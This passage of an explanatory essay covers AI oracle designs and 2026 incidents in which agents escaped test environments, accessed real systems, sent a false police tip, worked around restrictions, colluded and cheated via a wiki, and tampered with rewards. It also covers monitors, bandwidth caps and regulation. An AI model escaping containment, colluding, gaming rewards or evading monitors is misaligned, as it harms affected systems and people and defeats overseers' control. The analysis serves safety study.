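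Heitzig would remove this choice as well. He objects to counterfactual forecasts because they describe a world in which people don't read the answer, when people who ask a question know that they will. Suppose the founder's startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. Announcing 40% lowers the chance, announcing the new figure lowers it again, and the sequence settles at 10%. Under certain conditions on how people react, Heitzig's rule gives the range from 10% to 40%, so the oracle has nothing to choose. The range leaves out 90%, which would also be accurate if announced. A variant that includes every self-confirming answer gives 10% to 90%, which is too wide to help the founder much.

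Bengio and colleagues support their design with a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, with each possible Predictor weighted by how likely it is before training starts. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Like the bound for a short list of answers, this bound multiplies a baseline risk by the strength of selection.

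They argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many false reassurances that fit together, and that C is small because training never searches for these. They don't estimate either number. The argument for a tiny R is weaker if one fault can produce all the false reassurances. For example, if a network had learned to underestimate every danger involving computers, its false reassurances could fit together without any coordination.

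The bound covers only goals that arise inside a single Predictor. It doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or interactions between several Predictors, so it doesn't address oracles that cooperate because they reason alike. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one safeguard among several. For example, if an AI agent proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the possible harm, and partly independent controls would supplement that estimate.

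Building the Predictor would also be expensive, because the design rules out starting from an existing language model, which has already learned from ordinary text. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting that text into evidence must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm. They suggest that retraining an existing model on converted data could give some indication of whether the approach makes models safer.

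## What could people usefully ask an oracle under these limits?

Under these restrictions, an oracle can still choose between options that people have written, forecast figures that somebody will record, and predict work that people would otherwise do themselves. It can't do much of what makes an expert worth talking to, such as clarifying a question or explaining an answer. People still have to write the options, define success and sometimes run an expensive test.

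### The advice of 2012

In 2012, Armstrong and his colleagues advised oracle operators to ask narrow questions, prefer answers they could check and choose solutions they could reverse. They also suggested publishing a list of questions before anyone built the AI, and asking only those that won a nine-tenths majority.

A broad question such as "How can we end malaria?" lets the oracle choose the method, the side effects and even what counts as ending malaria. A narrow question such as "Which of these 32 compounds kills the parasite at the lowest dose?" lets it choose only the compound. A laboratory can test that compound before any patient takes it, which protects people if the answer is wrong. Using answers only for actions that can be reversed limits the damage from mistakes the test misses. A health service can withdraw a drug, for example, but nobody can recall genetically altered mosquitoes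 once they have bred in the wild.

The list and the vote guard against the people in charge. Operators who control a superintelligence may be tempted to ask how to get rich or win an election, and its early answers could influence what they ask next. If they fix the list before the AI exists, the AI can't influence which questions are on it. The vote stops a small group, or even a bare majority, from asking questions that would benefit it at everyone else's expense. The drawbacks are that just over a tenth of the voters can block any question, and nobody can ask a follow-up that isn't on the list.

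### When announcing an answer doesn't change it

A low-bandwidth oracle gets its reward after people have read its answer, so it needs questions whose best answer stays the best once people hear it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such questions "top answer preserving". They include a blank answer, ∅, in the list L to represent silence. If o is the answer that people hear and R(o′) is the reward for answering o′, the condition is

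argmax 𝔼[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax 𝔼[R(o′)],

where argmax picks out the answer o′ in L with the highest expected reward. On the left, people hear nothing, and we ask which answer would have scored best. On the right, people hear the answer and react before it is scored. If the two sides match, the oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle would.

Suppose the investment fund asks about only three companies, whose shares would rise by 6%, 4% and 1% if the oracle said nothing. As before, the oracle gets a reward of 1 if the company it names comes first, one half if that company comes second and 0 if it comes last.

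| Effect of being named | Reward for naming A (6%) | Reward for naming B (4%) | Reward for naming C (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shares rise by 1 extra point | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shares rise by 6 extra points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, any company the oracle names will win, so it has no reason to prefer A. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst for this design, because the oracle determines the outcome instead of describing it. If the fund paid according to the size of the rise, A would be the best answer again, but C would become the best answer if it were a small company whose shares jumped 15 points when the oracle named it. A simpler remedy is to tell fewer people the oracle's answer. Armstrong's sample question for *Contest*, his 2019 call for good questions, had the programmer invest discreetly in the chosen company.

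Natural disasters are a better subject. One entrant in the contest proposed asking an oracle which neighbourhoods to evacuate, and the answer wouldn't change where an earthquake strikes. But the entrant allowed any combination of neighbourhoods as an answer, so even with just 20 neighbourhoods, the list of possible answers would have more than a million entries and would no longer be short.

Questions about finished experiments meet the condition automatically. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a specially trained version of GPT-4.1, with access to a paper search, picked which of two research ideas had performed better. Each answer was one bit, and the results already existed. The model was right 64.4% of the time on ideas about language processing, far more often than human experts. If it were equally accurate in every comparison,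 the best of 32 ideas would win a five-round knockout about 11% of the time, compared with 3% with coin flips. That would help a laboratory choose what to try first, but it would still have to run experiments. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) suggests a similar use for much smaller models, which could shortlist ideas from AI research agents before anyone tests them.

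### Funding a recommended project and a random one

A foundation that asks an oracle which research project to fund will have trouble scoring the answer if it funds only the recommended project, because it has nothing to compare the results with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. This comparison can be entirely subjective.

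If the judges give the recommended project 70 points out of 100 after a year and the random one 45, the oracle's reward is 25. Since the oracle can't influence the random draw, it does best to name the project with the highest expected score. The second project also lets the judges compare the two, and anything that helps both, such as a good year for the whole field, cancels out. The drawback is that the foundation has to pay for a project that nobody recommended.

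The random grant is even more useful if the oracle also forecasts how well each project would do. Hudson's manager rejected the better plan because of a false forecast that nobody then tested. One known solution, according to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), is to give every option some chance of being chosen, as the random grant does.

In the contest, Armstrong described a slightly different reward, which the oracle receives only if the judges prefer its project to the random one. This changes which project it should name. Suppose a risky project has a 10% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0, a safe project always scores 8, and the random project scores 5. The risky project beats the random one by 5 points on average and the safe project beats it by 3, so an oracle rewarded by the difference in scores picks the risky project. An oracle rewarded only for winning picks the safe project,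 because it always beats the random one and the risky project does so only 10% of the time. A foundation hoping for breakthroughs should therefore reward the oracle by the difference in scores.

Either way, naming a project could help it win, because the judges may favour it and its researchers may work harder knowing that a superintelligence chose them. One entrant proposed a blind test to prevent this. The oracle secretly ranks a million experiments, and a program picks three at random for people to carry out. The oracle gets a reward if its ranking of the three matches that of a panel of experts. People see its ten top-ranked experiments, in random order, only afterwards.

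This removes the bias but hardly tests the top ten, which is the part of the ranking people will use. The chance that the three experiments include any of the top ten is about 30 in a million, so an oracle with another motive could put a dangerous experiment there and expect to lose almost nothing. A choice of ten experiments from a million also carries about 177 bits of information.

### Forecasts for a world that never heard them

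A counterfactual forecast describes what would happen without the forecast. It is useful only if that world resembles the real one, as with rainfall, or is interesting in itself, as with a disaster that people can still prevent. Heitzig proposes that an oracle report a range of probabilities, which shrinks to a single number when announcing it has no effect. Operators could therefore take a wide range as a sign that a counterfactual forecast might mislead them.

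People can also ask what would happen under each policy they might adopt. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. Any one overall forecast is then wrong, because a high one leads to few infections and a low one to many. But an oracle could correctly forecast many infections without distancing and few with it. This works as long as the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision. If a frightening forecast also kept people at home, the forecast for no distancing would be wrong.

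To score such a forecast, somebody has to carry out one of the policies after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this point about medicine. Suppose a hospital asks what share of 200 patients would recover on a new drug. If it gives nobody the drug when the answer is erased, the scoring program has no result. If the program records that as zero recoveries, the oracle's best forecast is zero, however good the drug is.

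The hospital must therefore commit to testing the drug after an erasure, and the oracle must expect it to do so. With a 1% chance of erasure, the hospital would run an average of one trial per hundred questions and get the other 99 answers without one. If it wanted to compare several drugs, it could pick one at random for each trial. The oracle couldn't influence that choice, because nobody would have seen its forecasts.

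This could save a lot of money and time, but only for questions that people are willing to test. For example, they can't ask what would happen if a particular reactor lost its cooling unless they are prepared to switch the cooling off.

Another contest entry reduces the gap between the two worlds by delaying the answer. A research team asks on which day of the coming year it will wish it had stopped its project. A program stores the answer and sends an alert on that day unless an erasure has occurred. If there was an erasure, the team learns of it only at the end of the year. The team then enters the day on which it should have stopped, and the oracle loses points equal to the square of its error. Until an alert arrives, the team can't tell which world it is in, so it behaves the same way in both. The answer is one of 365 days, or about 8.5 bits.

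### The 2019 contest

Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that were both safe and useful. He set aside $350 for each design's best question and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entries closed on 31 August 2019, and he announced the winners the following June in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*.

Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize for several related entries. In one, people ask the oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, over some future period. If an erasure occurs, the researchers write their posts as usual and a program measures how similar the prediction is to them. Otherwise, the researchers can read the predicted posts immediately and start from there. Because an episode without an erasure ends immediately, they could then ask a new oracle about the next period. If each prediction had a 1% chance of erasure,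 twelve monthly predictions in a row would have an 89% chance of avoiding it, though later predictions would build on any mistakes in earlier ones. When someone asked what would happen if a hostile AI wrote some of the posts, Wei Dai suggested using a research team's private forum instead.

Armstrong thought the best counterfactual entries all reported what people would have achieved if they had done the work. That saves time but doesn't go beyond human ability. Hubinger tried to go further by letting the person who supplies the correct answer after an erasure consult the oracle on smaller questions. One reader objected that the oracle could answer every question with an argument for repeating that same argument. If the argument persuaded people, each prediction would match the human answer perfectly. Hubinger considered giving rewards only when the answers to all the smaller questions were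 erased too, but people would then have to do all the work themselves. If each question were split into three parts, ten levels deep, they would have to answer more than 88,000 questions.

Wei Dai shared the low-bandwidth prize with a participant called William_S. In William_S's entry, people list possible criticisms of a plan for building a safe AI. They spend equal time on the criticism the oracle picks and on a random one, then reward the oracle if its pick proved more useful. This applies the funding method to people's attention, and the oracle needs only five bits to pick from a list of 32 criticisms. However, the oracle may pick whichever criticism will seem most insightful to the judges, a weakness that a participant pointed out in a similar entry.

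Wei Dai's entry suggests asking the oracle where police could find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. The oracle picks coordinates anywhere on Earth and an item from a list of places to look, such as a basement or a browser history. Police then search there, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a crime they uncover. The set of possible answers is large, since coordinates accurate to ten metres take about 42 bits on their own. Wei Dai acknowledged that the method could support a "minimally intrusive police state".

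Many entries fitted neither design. One participant posted twelve questions, including which global risk people neglect and how to win the contest. Armstrong replied that a low-bandwidth oracle needs a list of answers to choose from, and that these questions would be highly dangerous to ask a counterfactual oracle with unrestricted output. Others asked whether to release an AI that seemed safe, or what "good" means, without saying how to score the answer. After seeing the first entries, Armstrong also required participants to state how long the episode would last and how to calculate the outcome.

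Some entries used a score that gave the oracle no reason to answer well. In one, a counterfactual oracle predicts a screenplay meant to win support for longevity research, and its reward is the change in public opinion. After an erasure, the public sees only the screenplay that humans wrote, so the oracle gets the same reward whatever it predicts.

### Many short answers in a row

One entrant suggested combining the two designs to get long answers from short lists. Each oracle picks one option from a list, such as a design choice for a computer processor, and people nearly always read it and move on to the next oracle. In the rare case that an answer is erased, they stop asking, try a random option from the list, and reward the oracle only if it had picked the same one. Twenty oracles choosing from 32 options each would give 100 bits of advice. If each answer had a 1% chance of being erased,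 there would be an 82% chance that none were.

The entrant made the reward infinitely bad when the oracle's pick differed from the random one, which would make every answer equally bad on average. A reward of zero would work. But with 32 options, the two picks would match in only one erasure out of 32, or once in 3,200 questions, so an oracle that had to learn from these rewards would learn very slowly.

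A hundred bits allows far too many possible answers for the safety guarantee that a short list gives, so this method relies on the oracles' incentives. The post *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* shows how those incentives can fail when oracles run side by side. In its example, one oracle forecasts crop yields and another forecasts share prices. Each considers a world where its own answer is erased and the other's answer contains a coded hostile AI, which takes control and makes the erased forecast come true. Stopping at the first erasure should help, because an oracle then gets a reward only in a world where no later oracle in the series answers. The first oracle has no other oracle in the series to rely on, and the second could rely only on the first. Oracles that other people run could still cause the problem.

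### Follow-up questions, explanations and new designs

Without follow-up questions, people have to notice every ambiguity in advance. A contest entrant recalled a forecasting tournament question about whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. They did, but the treaty collapsed two days later. Forecasters who had thought a lasting peace unlikely got the question wrong. An oracle that foresaw the short-lived treaty would have answered "yes" and misled anybody who wanted to know about peace. A human expert would have asked whether the question was about a signed treaty or a lasting peace. Operators can put a clearer question to a new oracle, but first they have to realise that the original question was unclear.

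Without explanations, an oracle can point to the weakest paragraph in a safety plan but can't say what is wrong with it. One late entrant proposed adding hints from a fixed list, such as "this is just an analogy" or "keep thinking along these lines". A choice among four hints would add only two bits to the output, but the reader would learn very little from it. Bengio and colleagues would allow much more, letting their Predictor return the intermediate statements behind a probability, such as the outline of a proof. These statements restore some of the value of an explanation, but they also reopen a wide channel, so the proposal depends on their argument that training won't give the Predictor goals of its own.

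Open-ended design is the greatest loss. A low-bandwidth oracle can choose between designs but can invent one only by assembling it from many small choices. A counterfactual oracle can write a new design if a program can score it. Contest entrants suggested asking for software that plays a game well, or for a short program that estimates how long mice with cancer would survive, scored against records of 100 real mice. A new engine or medicine is harder, because it must be tested after an erasure, when nobody may read the design. An automated factory would have to build and test it without any human inspecting it first.

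## Do AI developers restrict their systems' channels today?

AI developers do restrict what their systems can reach, mainly to prevent theft, misuse and hacking. But the products they sell are the opposite of an oracle. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Since September 2026, OpenAI has also offered personal agents called Dots, each of which runs on its own virtual computer. A Dot can monitor websites, write emails, book restaurants and order groceries. It can also sign in with its owner's saved passwords and make purchases the owner authorises.

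An oracle answers and stops, and in many proposals its operators erase its memory before the next question. By contrast, a Dot, OpenAI's personal agent, is always on, acts without waiting for a question and remembers what its owner likes. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* notes that owners can't delete single memories, only the whole Dot. The owner is the nearest thing to a gatekeeper and can stop a task at any time. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that Dots now ask less often for permission they already have, though they still check before important actions.

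A chatbot without such tools is closer to an oracle, because it only produces text. But it holds the long two-way conversations that experiments have found persuasive, and its users can do whatever they like with the answers.

### Caps on outgoing data

The closest thing to a bandwidth cap in current practice is meant to prevent theft of the AI. In May 2025, Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy of a model. Anthropic called these controls preliminary. They work because the weights are so large that copying them quickly causes a conspicuous burst of traffic, while copying them slowly gives security systems more time to detect the theft.

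Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the cap is one megabit per second. Copying the weights would take about 93 days, and a thief caught after one day would have about 1% of them. But a persuasive letter as long as the oracle's page of reasons, or 20,000 bits, would get out in a fiftieth of a second. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users read one page of that length a week, sending them all would take only about 40 megabits per second.

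A cap of this kind therefore does nothing to stop persuasion, and isn't meant to. It does hinder one kind of escape, in which an AI copies its own weights to outside computers. The caps in oracle proposals are far tighter. The investment fund's oracle sends five bits a week, an amount the cap in the example would let through in five millionths of a second.

OpenAI has described similar safeguards for its unreleased model weights. They include restrictions on outgoing traffic, private network links and approval by several people, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

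Anthropic's 2025 measures also included a filter on what the model tells its users. Programs called classifiers read the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop users from extracting long chains of instructions, and Anthropic says they aren't meant to catch single facts that anybody can look up. By 2026 its public models also had classifiers against malware and other prohibited hacking. Such filters wouldn't stop the AI from arguing that it should be trusted or from hiding a code in its choice of words, because they aren't designed to detect either.

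### The incidents of 2026

Developers often cut off or limit a model's internet access while training or testing it. In 2026 several of these restrictions failed. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside company had mistakenly left internet access open in its test environment, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out. Their instructions said that they had no internet access.

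In September, outside researchers published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which analyzes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents posted to a little-used German wiki, where they shared answers and helped one another cheat. The researchers' best guess is that the agents had a timed research task and were supposed to read the internet but not write to it.

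OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" on 5 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). In its full statement, included in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI wrote that it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour already described in its research publications, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such cases. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites.

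Oracle designers had discussed in theory the danger that copies of a system might leave messages for one another, and the wiki posts are a real case of it. Outsiders found the posts because the agents wrote mostly in text that anybody could read, and coded messages would have been harder to notice.

On 9 October Anthropic reported further unintended actions, some on US government websites. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that a model sent the police a false tip about a homicide, which the police system marked as spam. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company judged the effects minimal. It still suspended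 live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

### What the incidents say about boxes

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a perfect physical box so that they could study the danger from an AI's answers alone. Operators evidently can't assume this, because a capable system got past some boundaries and at least one other was never in place.

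Operators were also slow to notice these incidents. On 23 July, Anthropic began a review that uncovered several, the earliest of which it dates to April. The model sent the police tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later. A box that fails unnoticed may be worse than no box if people run riskier tests because they believe the AI can't reach anything.

The agents in these incidents could use websites or run programs, so none of the incidents tested an answer-only design. An oracle that can only name one of 32 companies has no such tools, as long as its box is secure. None of the agents needed to persuade a gatekeeper either, so the incidents are no evidence about whether people would resist a boxed AI's arguments, or whether erasures would remove its reason to manipulate them.

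Anthropic's July incidents suggest that an AI that cares only about the current episode is safe only if it can do very little within that episode. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to recklessness, meaning that the model was willing to do harm on the real internet to complete a narrow task. An agent can do that without a long-term plan. It may take hundreds of actions before its task ends, and any of them could improve its score. By contrast, Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle takes only one action, giving its answer.

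The July incidents also suggest that giving an AI false beliefs is risky, a method of control that Armstrong rejected but SilentCal's oracle depends on. In Anthropic's tests, the models had been told that their surroundings were simulated. When they found evidence that they had reached the real internet, they may have dismissed it and attacked real systems in the belief that these were part of the exercise. Anthropic has not determined how much the models understood. It now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access, so that the instruction still applies if the model does have access.

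Anthropic suspects that faulty training contributed. To study this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. This is discouraging for counterfactual oracles, which need a scoring program that the AI won't attack. The experiment doesn't contradict Christiano's argument that ordinary supervised training wouldn't push a model towards tampering, because Anthropic used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for whatever it does to score well. But it shows that a developer can accidentally make a model willing to tamper. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had flagged more than a tenth of the environments it was using for this kind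 of training, for problems that included cheating and broken tasks.

### What the developers closed afterwards

Both companies responded by restricting networks and watching their models more closely. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests now run without internet access unless a test needs it, and the only outside connection is to the model. Before a series of tests, the testers are supposed to check the settings and have the model try to escape under close supervision. Anthropic's computing clusters also block all outgoing traffic by default, but that change came from a company-wide security effort that began in April, before the company discovered the incidents.

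Anthropic concluded that it had relied on a single layer of defence where it needed several. Extra layers matter because developers run such tests thousands of times. A barrier that fails in one run out of 1,000 has a 99% chance of failing at least once in 5,000 runs. If a second barrier had the same failure rate, the chance of both failing in the same run at any point in those 5,000 would be about 0.5%, provided that they fail independently and no single wrong setting can disable both.

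One of the new layers is a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. In the chess experiments with imposters, a filter that could stop the AI in this way did better than one that only advised the other players.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. An hour's delay matters more when an agent has a network connection than when a person is reading a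 persuasive answer, so OpenAI also separates risky work from the internet. It says it designed these controls so that a single failure wouldn't let the model escape.

The next table sets these measures beside the restrictions that oracle designers proposed.

| Proposed restriction | Nearest published practice | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | Rules about which networks and actions a test allows | The AI can still write freely within them |
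| Bandwidth cap | Anthropic's limits on outgoing data | Protects large files, not readers |
| Delay | OpenAI staff can pause suspicious work | The AI may already have acted |
| Filter | Anthropic's classifiers for weapons, hacking and escapes | Doesn't look for persuasion in general |
| Counterfactual oracle | None in either company's account | Both companies reward models for work that people or programs see |

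### Why they don't go further

The most obvious reason is commercial. People pay for a Dot because it does their errands, and a system that could only choose from a list would lack most of what they pay for. Even restrictions that customers never see take resources and delay other work. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time.

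If only one company restricts its systems' channels, it may lose ground to its rivals. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the industry, which requires verifiable coordination among governments and companies. It has said it wants a lawful mechanism for industry-wide pacing as soon as possible. Until one exists, each developer has to weigh tighter restrictions against the chance that a less careful competitor will get ahead.

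A deeper objection, which would hold even if boxing placed no burden on developers, is that a box protects people only from the AI inside it. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of a disastrous escape in a given year. The chance of at least one escape is about 40%. If one developer builds a perfect box, that chance falls only to 37%.

Some supporters of oracles see them as a way to use a temporary lead. The first group to build an oracle would ask it how to make later systems safe, and would have to finish before somebody else built an unboxed AI. A narrow channel makes this harder. If the nearest rival is six months behind, an oracle that sends one five-bit answer a week can give its owners 26 answers, or 130 bits in total. They could widen the channel to learn faster, but they would give up some of the protection they built the oracle for.

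Supporters of boxing reply that a box can be worth having even if it holds for only a few months and contains only some systems. A chess program that would beat an amateur every time may lose if it starts without its queen and rooks. Restrictions could similarly handicap an AI while people look for faults in it, though nobody knows how large a handicap a superintelligence would need.

This argument is strongest during testing. Developers often remove a model's ordinary safeguards to measure what it can do, so it may be at its most dangerous before release. They also have the least to lose by isolating it then, because customers aren't using it yet. Some abilities are hard to measure without a live connection, and Anthropic dropped some public evaluations in October and moved others offline. But a company can isolate its models during testing without waiting for its rivals, and doing so would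 have prevented the July incidents in which internet access was open by mistake.

### Do any rules require a narrower channel?

Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal rules that restrict their systems' channels. Anthropic introduced its data caps and weapons filters under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger protections as models become more capable. OpenAI requires its strictest isolation for work with its Astra models and other hacking-related work. Neither company describes a rule that limits how much output a model may give a person.

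The American proposals of 2026 focus on testing, reporting and emergencies. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announces a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government could order a company to cut off users or disable a capability after certain incidents, such as an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut down. Such an order could close a channel, but the bill does not limit channels during normal operation.

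Other bills would act earlier. Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, write that the Frontier Act would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports. A Senate draft would give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A bill introduced in November would give the National Security Agency at least 30 days to examine a powerful model before its release (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The agency would look for abilities that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not for persuasive ability. An executive order of June 2026 already lets developers volunteer to give the government access before release. None of these summaries mentions a standing cap on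 outputs or a general ban on network access.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the concerns behind boxing. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address the risks of harmful manipulation and of AI acting outside human control, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that they must document their safety tests and report serious incidents. Companies can choose how to address the risks. A developer could try narrowing a system's channels, but also improving its training or monitoring.

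The summer's incidents may show how far the duties reach. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, although its spokesperson has confirmed only requests for information. The Act exempts some research, and some lawyers think it doesn't cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official read the exemption more narrowly in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but that they will apply if a model gets out and affects the European market. On that reading, a developer doesn't have to close a model's channel during a test but may be held responsible if the model gets out through it.
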